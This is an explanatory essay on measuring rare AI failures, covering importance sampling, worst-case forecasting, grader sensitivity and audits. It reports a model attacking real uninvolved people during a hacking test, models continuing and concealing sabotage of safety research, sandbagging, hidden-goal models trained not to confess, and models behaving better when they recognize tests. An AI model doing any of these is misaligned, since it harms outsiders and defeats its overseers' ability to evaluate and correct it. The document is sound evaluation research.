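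Their check is weakest for the rarest harms. They compared each estimate with 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer if the rate were 1 in 10,000. A count of one gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. That would exclude about four in five requests for Olmo-3-7B, so the check provides little evidence about the cases where testers most need an estimate.

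Angell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method needs access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so outside researchers can't use it on a closed commercial model. They also tested small models that answered single requests without extended reasoning. Longer outputs are harder because the weight given to an answer in the estimate is a product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token. A 1% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

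The judge can also be wrong, and importance sampling can magnify its mistakes. A refusal is usually more probable in the original model than in the modified one, so its weight is usually above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 1.8 among 500 draws, the estimate rises by 0.36 percentage points. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that error is 36 times the true rate.

Later tests by other researchers were less favorable to importance sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a weighted ensemble method, which draws only from the original model. This method pauses a large set of half-written answers at intervals, copies those that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining answers so that each group keeps its correct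 total probability.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 draws per estimate and five estimates for each kind of harm. The table shows the error of the average estimate. The last column gives the typical error of an estimate from the same number of plain samples, calculated from the harm rate.

| Kind of harm | Harm rate (10,000 plain samples) | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling |
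|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beat plain sampling. For disinformation, the modified model gave harmful answers in only 2.34% of draws, slightly less often than the original, so importance sampling had no advantage. A poorly chosen modified model probably explains much of the error. These harm rates are also high enough that testers would not need a special method.

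The same researchers also studied a rarer event, toxic output from a tiny model that writes children's stories. The model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The modified model did so in 45% of draws, but the weights were so uneven that the estimates varied more than they would have with plain sampling. The best version of the weighted ensemble method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

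Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the answers they had already drawn. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the modified model had been chosen to produce only the worst stories. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used the model's internal signals were off by about 1% to 2%. A company that uses importance sampling should therefore expect to choose a new modified model and draw new answers if it broadens its definition of a harmful answer.

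The best evidence for much rarer events comes from Yang and colleagues, who estimated more than 300 probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a model's output, because the token's true probability can be calculated accurately without waiting for it to appear. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their version of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the preparation of the modified model.

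A single estimate could still be far off. With 128 draws from GPT-2, an early language model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show whether a new model is twice as dangerous as the last. A harmful answer is also much harder to recognize than a token.

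### Rare inputs and behavior that comes in degrees

Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and let the answer vary. In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the input instead. They estimated how often a random string of text would lead a model to choose a particular next token, using models that always chose the most probable one.

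Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating the probability that a model outputs a rare token. They ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method computation equivalent to 65,536 model runs. One method was importance sampling over inputs. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one input that produces the token. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without such an input, but it has to assume that the tail has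 a certain shape.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a less biased method, but Wu and Hilton's scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. For a decision about whether to release a model, a moderate overestimate is probably the safer error, because it leads to more testing, while an underestimate may end the testing.

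*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Markov chain, which repeatedly alters a piece of text and tends to keep changes that move it toward the rare behavior. The researchers chose text too hard for children to read as their rare behavior, and compared the results with 4.2 million plain samples from another small model of children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found no instances of those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

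When a behavior comes in degrees, testers can split a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an answer of more than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 3,000, and 10% of those produce more than 10,000. The probability of an answer longer than 10,000 words is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Testers can estimate each 10% from a modest sample if they can generate new prompts that pass the previous level.

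Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate the probability of excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 prompts and no access to the models' weights. However, the probabilities hold only for prompts generated by the mathematical procedure they used. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

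### Forecasting the worst request

A model in use may receive billions of requests, and a few of them may account for most of the danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how risky the worst request would be from a much smaller test. Their method is based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

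1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behavior. This can be above zero even if no answer in an ordinary test would show it.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the expected score of the riskiest request among n.

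The straight line is an assumption. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is approximately straight on this scale.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has a harm probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 in 1,000 has a harm probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Extending the line through these two points gives the last two rows of this table.

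| Number of requests | Harm probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the riskiest of the 1,000 requests had a harm probability of 1 in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time,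 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

In most of these tests, the "true value" was the probability that the model would give one particular sentence of instructions. Calculating this takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether a key term appeared. Their predictions of whether the worst request would have a harm probability above 50% were correct 75% of the time.

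They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned options in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to these questions may not predict what it does when it can act.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is deeper down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly.

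### Where the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in actual use would include about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results would then describe only the common kinds of prompt.

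One test of the forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A prompt's risk was the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it used 250 prompts to predict the highest risk among 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60.

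This is stronger evidence about real traffic than Jones and colleagues' tests, in which one procedure generated all the requests for a given substance. Requests generated the same way are more likely to form a smooth tail than requests from many people with different aims. Still, an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, and all the prompts came from one collection.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. They warn that a model trained this way may lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, and they recommend checking it with measures not used in training.

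### How rewording moves the estimate

A harm rate estimated for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the rate for another wording. Angell and colleagues reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the models' safety training, yet for some requests the rewording changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. It rose to 0.15% when a rewording used "belittle" instead. One rewording of the request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had raised Phi-4's estimate to 19%. For that same request, the worst rewording raised the estimate from about one in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

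The figure of 5 in a trillion is uncertain because it is too small to check by plain sampling and the modified model may have missed some harmful answers. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the change. Angell and colleagues therefore used plain sampling to draw 100 answers to each of 100 requests and 100 to the worst rewording of each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
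|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, although a typical rewording would change the rate less than the worst one does.

The overall harm rate depends mostly on the worst wordings. If users chose equally among the original xenophobia request and its 25 rewordings, the rewording with the 19% estimate would by itself raise Phi-4's overall harm rate on that request to at least 0.7%. Ten thousand harmless answers to the original wording would not have revealed this. Testers with a fixed budget will usually learn more from a few answers to each of many wordings than from thousands of answers to one.

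Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst harm rate among unseen requests. They put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set, used it to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets, which made the task considerably easier than predicting the risk of a new kind of request.

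### When an estimate can replace a zero count

Importance sampling can turn "0 harmful answers in 10,000" into a useful estimate if several conditions hold:

- The testers can calculate the probability of each answer in both the original and the modified model.
- The modified model gives harmful answers often and in many different forms.
- The judge almost never flags a safe answer.
- The method gives the right answer for a similar but more common behavior, which the testers can check with plain sampling.
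- Different modified models give similar estimates.

If the modified model doesn't produce the behavior either, the testers still have only a zero count. With no events in 500 draws, the upper bound on the modified model's harm rate is about 0.6%. The original model's rate could be higher, because the modification may have made the original's harmful answers less likely.

The forecasting method also needs requests with harm probabilities above zero. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to ten such requests. For substances with fewer than ten after 100 answers per request, they increased the number of answers to 500. If nearly every request still showed zero, they would have no tail to fit.

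Neither method would have helped Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, which had only nine complete successes. Researchers can't calculate how likely a person was to carry out a particular series of laboratory steps, so they can't weight results from easier conditions. Long conversations pose a milder version of this problem. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user with a model, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

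When an estimate is possible, testers should publish it with the zero count and its upper bound. A report might give 0 harmful answers in 10,000, an upper bound of 0.03%, and an importance sampling estimate of one in a million. The estimate is 300 times lower than the bound, but it is reliable only if the modified model covered the ways the original can fail. Readers who doubt that it did can still use the bound.

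## Whether the test could have registered the behavior

The bound of 0.03% for 10,000 clean trials assumes that the test registers the behavior every time it occurs, but real tests miss some cases. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it registers the behavior when it occurs. A zero count can't be turned into a bound on the true rate without at least a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity.

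### A bound that allows for missed events

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of trials, and the test registers a share s of those events. Each trial then has a probability of p × s of producing a registered event. Putting p × s in place of p in the rule of three gives:

upper bound on the true rate ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 10,000 clean trials and s = 0.3, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A perfect test would have given the same bound after 3,000 trials.

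| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 1% |
| 0.003 | 10% |
| Unknown | None |

The last row has no bound because s could be zero. A test that never registers the behavior gives a clean result for every model, however many trials the testers run.

Testers can estimate s by running the test on cases they know to have the behavior, but this estimate is uncertain. If the test registers 3 of 10 known cases, s could plausibly be as low as 0.087, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.34%. (Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%.) If the test registers 30 of 100 known cases, the bound is about 0.13%. To get the same improvement without the extra 90 known cases, testers would need about 16,000 more clean trials.

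An average sensitivity can also mislead. A grader might catch 90% of crude sabotage and no subtle sabotage. If all the known cases were crude, the testers would measure s as 0.9 and calculate a tight bound, but the bound would not apply to subtle sabotage.

### Weak elicitation, missed cases and unfamiliar inputs

A test can lose sensitivity at several stages, and the losses compound. If a behavior appears 60% as often in the test as in actual use, and the grader catches half of the cases that appear, then s is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

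When a test misses a behavior, the cause is often weak elicitation, meaning that the testers don't draw out what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from tests of hacking ability. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in an early test. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The early test registered about one-fourteenth of the successes the model was capable of on the first attempt.

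Graders can miss cases too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Its automated grader for detecting AI models sabotaging safety research was hard to tune because the researchers had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. The grader flagged a few transcripts, and the ones that human reviewers read were all false alarms.

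Reviewing flagged transcripts shows how many alarms are false, but not how many cases the grader missed. To measure the misses, testers need transcripts that contain sabotage, which they may have to write themselves. They also need to give the grader evidence beyond the transcript, since some of the damage that Khurdi's agents did would not have been visible in a transcript alone.

The third kind of loss comes from test inputs that differ from those in actual use. If the test left out a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, the model could give a harmful answer to every such request. Ten thousand clean trials on the other kinds would put the upper bound on the overall rate of harmful answers at about 2.03%, and a million would lower it only to 2.0003%.

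Safety training can create such gaps. Kaur notes that a model may learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the underlying harm, so the same request in another language may succeed. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model refuses across rewordings and how well it resists types of attack not in the original test.

What a model says about a situation can also differ from what it does in that situation. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications that the target was a real, uninvolved person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly,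 it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A test made up of such questions would almost never have detected the behavior.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that can reveal a test. One is an unrealistic environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't write like a person. The other is the task itself, because few real users ask a model to do something that would let it sabotage safety research.

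Souly and colleagues had some success with the first problem. They built a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant and gave it ordinary tasks based on their own institute's work. When asked to pick out the simulated session from a pair, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because the most dangerous opportunities are rare in actual use.

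Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an imperfect measure of how often it recognizes a test. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested in these tests, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is another zero count from a method that may have been unable to detect the behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built a larger test, with 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack outsiders. The table shows three of the eight models they tested.

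| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack on outsiders | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The rule of three gives upper bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. These bounds assume independent runs, but the researchers repeated each exercise three or five times. If repeats of an exercise always gave the same result, both bounds would be about 3%.

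The two zero results also have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons for not attacking, but the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

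Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it said its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real. However, Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated during the July incident, so a model's belief that nobody can be hurt is a poor reason to dismiss an attack.

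Reflection ran 320 audits per model to see whether its models would weaken human control over them. It tried to deal with recognition by dropping any run that a judge rated as aware of the test. It also dropped runs that were invalid, never reached the relevant decision, or lacked evidence of what happened. Dropping runs that never reached the decision makes sense, because the model had no opportunity to misbehave. The awareness filter is less effective, since a model may recognize a test without saying so. It also leaves fewer trials, which raises the upper bound for a zero count. If the judge removed 200 of the 320 runs, that bound would rise from 0.9% to 2.5%.

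### The sabotage evaluations

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports 2026 results for four Anthropic models, which acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios. UK AISI ran two tests that measure different things.

The unprompted test measures whether a model starts sabotage by itself. The model gets a safety research task, such as adjusting the behavior of a future model, and has an opportunity to do it badly on purpose. The continuation test measures what a model does when sabotage is already under way. The testers cut off a separate model's sabotage attempt partway and have the tested model take over. It can report and correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage.

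| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Active continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | None |

UK AISI's summary of the results gives the number of scenarios but not the number of runs, so readers can't calculate the upper bounds from it. If a model went through each of the 297 scenarios once, the upper bound on the rate of unprompted sabotage would be about 1% if the test detected every instance and 3.4% if it detected 30% of them.

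The 7% applies only once Mythos Preview has inherited a sabotage attempt, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would sabotage research in actual use. A model could inherit an attempt if several models share a project, but nobody knows how often that would happen. Multiplying the 1% bound by 7% would not give a valid estimate either, because a model that started sabotage by itself would probably continue it more often than one that inherited it.

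The continuation test shows that three of the models can carry out sabotage and that the testers can detect at least some of it, but not what share of unprompted sabotage they would detect. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which gives the same percentages from external testing, reports that when the model continued sabotage, its output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A grader without access to the reasoning could easily miss such cases.

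A zero is also less informative when models refuse the task. In the earlier round that Souly and colleagues describe, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. A model can't sabotage a task it has openly declined, so the refused runs should not count as full trials. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which makes their zeros somewhat more informative.

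The largest remaining doubt is whether the models recognized the test. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of the unprompted runs, and Opus 4.6 never did. But when asked to tell real sessions from simulated versions of ordinary tasks, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. Opus 4.6 was therefore almost as good at recognizing a simulation, even though it never mentioned the possibility unprompted. For this reason, the system card advises caution in interpreting the zero.

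### Positive controls

A positive control is a case known to have the behavior, which testers use to check that their test can detect it. Mythos 5 can serve as one for the simulated hacking exercises because it had already attacked outsiders in a real incident. The test registered attempted attacks in 60% of Mythos 5's runs, so the zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are more informative than they would be if no model had ever failed the test.

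Many dangerous behaviors have no natural examples, so researchers train models to show them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

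With only a chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write varied text for the tested model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Results varied widely around these averages. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. For one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 15 of 16 with the best tool.

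How the researchers planted the behavior also mattered. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that develops a dangerous behavior by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model. But a model with an accidental flaw may not have been trained to conceal it.

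In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams of human testers found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

A test that flags every model would catch all the positive controls, so testers need harmless models as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities by doing badly on tests. Another team had up to 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

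The second team was right about only one of the five models. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbagging models, but cleared the other. In a second phase, when the team could also train the models, it was right about two. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models can't give reliable detection rates, and the first team had deliberately made the harmless models look suspicious. Still, the result shows why testers need to know how a test performs on safe models before they rely on its verdicts.

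### Elicitation rates

Kaur includes both kinds of control in the likelihood ratio for a clean result by using two elicitation rates:

- q₁ is the probability that the testing procedure brings out harm if risk is elevated.
- q₀ is the probability that it brings out harm if risk is acceptable.

After n independent attempts that all fail to bring out harm:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

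The first row of the table is Kaur's earlier example of an expert campaign. In Kaur's other two examples, the campaign succeeds as often against unsafe models as in the first example, but far more often against acceptable ones.

| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio, one failed campaign | Likelihood ratio, five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
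| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Five failed campaigns in the second row are weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the first, because the procedure also succeeds against most acceptable models. In the third row, failure provides no evidence. If a company reports only its attack success rate, readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

For an ordinary set of prompts, q₁ is the elevated harm rate times the test's sensitivity, and q₀ is the acceptable rate times the same sensitivity. With 10,000 clean prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, a perfect test would cut the odds of elevated risk about 149-fold, but a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 would cut them only about 4.5-fold.

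The AuditBench results give a rough estimate of how much evidence one clean audit provides. If q₁ is 0.355 and the investigator never raises a false alarm (q₀ = 0), the likelihood ratio is 0.645. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model had a hidden behavior should lower it to about 39%, or to about 30% if the investigator used the best tool. Both figures are too low, because an investigator that has to make ten guesses will sometimes accuse a harmless model. When testers can't measure q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which makes the clean result weaker evidence.

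### Can a clean result be evidence of safety?

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests can show what a model can do but can never set an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody can tell whether the testers have found everything the model can do. They are right that a new method can always reveal more, as one did with GPT-4 Turbo.

Failing to elicit a capability can by itself be strong evidence that a model lacks it, but only if the test is known to be sensitive. If a procedure had found the capability in 95% of comparable models known to have it, and almost never reported it in models without it, one failure would cut the odds that the model has it about twentyfold.

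Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse if the testers were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This standard is more achievable, but the conclusion holds only until attackers get better methods. They see no such standard for a misaligned AI acting by itself, because it might use abilities that no tester had drawn out.

The argument that a company's safety report would look the same for a deceptive model as for a safe one holds only if the deceptive model behaves well in every test. If it always did, the likelihood ratio for a clean report would be 1. But suppose a deceptive model recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in 20% of the others. It would misbehave in 2% of tests overall, so 300 independent tests would have a 99.8% chance of catching it at least once, if the grader missed nothing.

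The argument therefore applies most strongly to models that recognize nearly every test, or that misbehave only when they are sure of getting away with it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that its method might not catch the second kind of model. Mythos 5 was neither kind, since it rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested and it failed most of the runs. The argument applies more strongly to the newer models, which suspect such tests much more often.

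One reply is that companies also test earlier versions of a model, which may be worse at hiding deception. This reply is reasonable if the companies don't use the results to train the model. But if a company keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the training may remove the behavior only from situations like those in the tests.

Kaur's position seems the most convincing of these: a test with measured elicitation rates does supply evidence. But it depends on how closely the controls resemble the model under test. Kaur points out that if the model recognizes tests and the control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high. The 60% rate for Mythos 5, for example, may greatly overstate how often the same exercises would expose a dangerous model that is as suspicious as Opus 5.5. When controls give a range of results, using the lowest is safer. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest AuditBench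 models, one clean audit would lower the probability of a hidden behavior only from 50% to about 44%, even with no false alarms.

### Why more trials do not repair a shared blind spot

Repeated trials help when each one has a separate chance of registering the behavior, but not if the same weakness affects all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognize something common to every scenario in a test and behave perfectly throughout. Otherwise, each run has a 1% chance of exposing the model. A safe model always passes.

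| Clean runs | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Probability of danger, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 300 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 17% |

Going from 100 runs to 1,000 is worthwhile, but the next 999,000 add practically nothing. The usual formula for independent trials would show the upper bound falling a thousandfold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 runs.

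Kaur makes this point using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy produces every test result. Combining the results can't provide more information about the model's safety than the strategy itself contains.

The AuditBench investigator's results show a similar effect that does not depend on the model recognizing a test. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would all fail only about 1% of the time. But for the model skeptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and at that rate ten runs would all fail about 52% of the time. With the best tool, 15 of 16 runs succeeded, so switching to it would help far more than repeating the same interview.

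A second test is most useful if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the first. Testers could use a different elicitation method, a grader that checks what the model did instead of what it reported, or monitoring of actual use. UK AISI discovered Mythos 5's attack on real people during a test designed to measure hacking ability, not alignment.

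## When a study fails to detect spread among AI agents

Testing one model at a time can't show whether a dangerous behavior would spread between AI agents. Some researchers have looked for spread on Moltbook, a social network that launched on January 28, 2026. Every account belongs to an AI agent that a person has set up with private instructions. The agents post, comment and vote in communities organized by topic.

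For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, about half of everything posted. They searched for mentions of 47 capabilities: 29 benign ones such as Python, 11 dual-use ones such as trading, and 7 risky ones such as software exploits. The timing of the mentions suggested spread for the benign and dual-use capabilities but not for the risky ones. These data don't establish that agents pass on useful ideas and ignore dangerous ones.

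### Shuffling the timestamps

When several agents in a community mention a capability, they may have picked it up from one another, or each may have raised it independently. If they copy one another, their mentions should come close together in time. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test, which compares the real data with many randomly rearranged versions:

1. Calculate a score for how closely the mentions cluster in time.
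2. Shuffle the timestamps among the mentions, without changing which agent posted in which community.
3. Calculate the score again, and repeat the shuffle 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data.

Suppose agents mention a capability four times, at 1:00 and 2:00 in one community and at 9:00 and 10:00 in another. The score is the number of mentions that follow another in the same community within an hour, so the real data score 2. A shuffle is equally likely to put the 1:00 mention in the same community as the one at 2:00, 9:00 or 10:00. Pairing it with the 2:00 mention gives a score of 2 and the other pairings give 0, so the p-value is 1/3. With only four mentions, even perfect clustering can't reach statistical significance.

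The table gives the Moltbook results, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeded the average shuffled score. We calculated the numbers of agents from other figures in the paper.

| Category | Capabilities | Agents who mentioned one | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | about 10,500 | 2.44 | 0.005 |
| Dual-use | 11 | about 13,200 | 9.07 | below 0.001 |
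| Risky | 7 | about 3,800 | not given | 0.993 |

Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian introduced the method in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* to separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Homophily affects who does something, but in their model it doesn't affect the order in which people do it. Shuffling the times of people's actions should therefore change the result only if there is influence. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, they found that friends used similar tags, but they found no sign of influence in the timing.

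The test assumes that, without influence, any agent was equally likely to have posted at any of the recorded times. This is doubtful on a new site. A community founded on day 8 has no posts from the first week, but shuffling the timestamps will give it some, so its real posts will look clustered even if no agent copied another. *Influence Analysis in the Blogosphere* (2012) assumed only that conditions were roughly stable within 12 hours. Shuffling the Moltbook timestamps only within such short periods would make the two significant results more convincing.

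### A p-value close to 1

A p-value of 0.993 is more unusual than an ordinary null result. About 993 of the 1,000 shuffles scored at least as high as the real data. If the risky mentions had no tendency to cluster and the test worked as intended, a p-value this high would occur less than 1% of the time.

Ties could explain the high p-value. If the score can take only a few values, most shuffles may have scored exactly the same as the real data, and the p-value counts every tie as "at least as high". Counting each tie as half would avoid this. If all 993 shuffles were ties, the corrected p-value would be about 0.50, and the real data would be typical of the shuffles. But with about 3,800 agents, that many ties would be surprising unless the score was very coarse.

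The other possibility is reverse clustering, where the mentions were more evenly spaced than chance would make them. This could happen if agents post on fixed schedules or avoid a subject somebody has just raised. If there were no ties, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.014, a significant result in the opposite direction.

An experiment with teams of AI agents shows how a one-sided test can hide an effect opposite to the one predicted. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, told agents not to discuss their tasks and predicted that fewer would do so if they knew a human auditor was reading the team chat. Instead, 6.3% of the monitored agents discussed their tasks, compared with 3.2% of the others. The one-sided p-value was above 0.99, so a reader who saw only "not significant" would have missed that monitoring clearly had an effect,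 with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.42 to 5.42.

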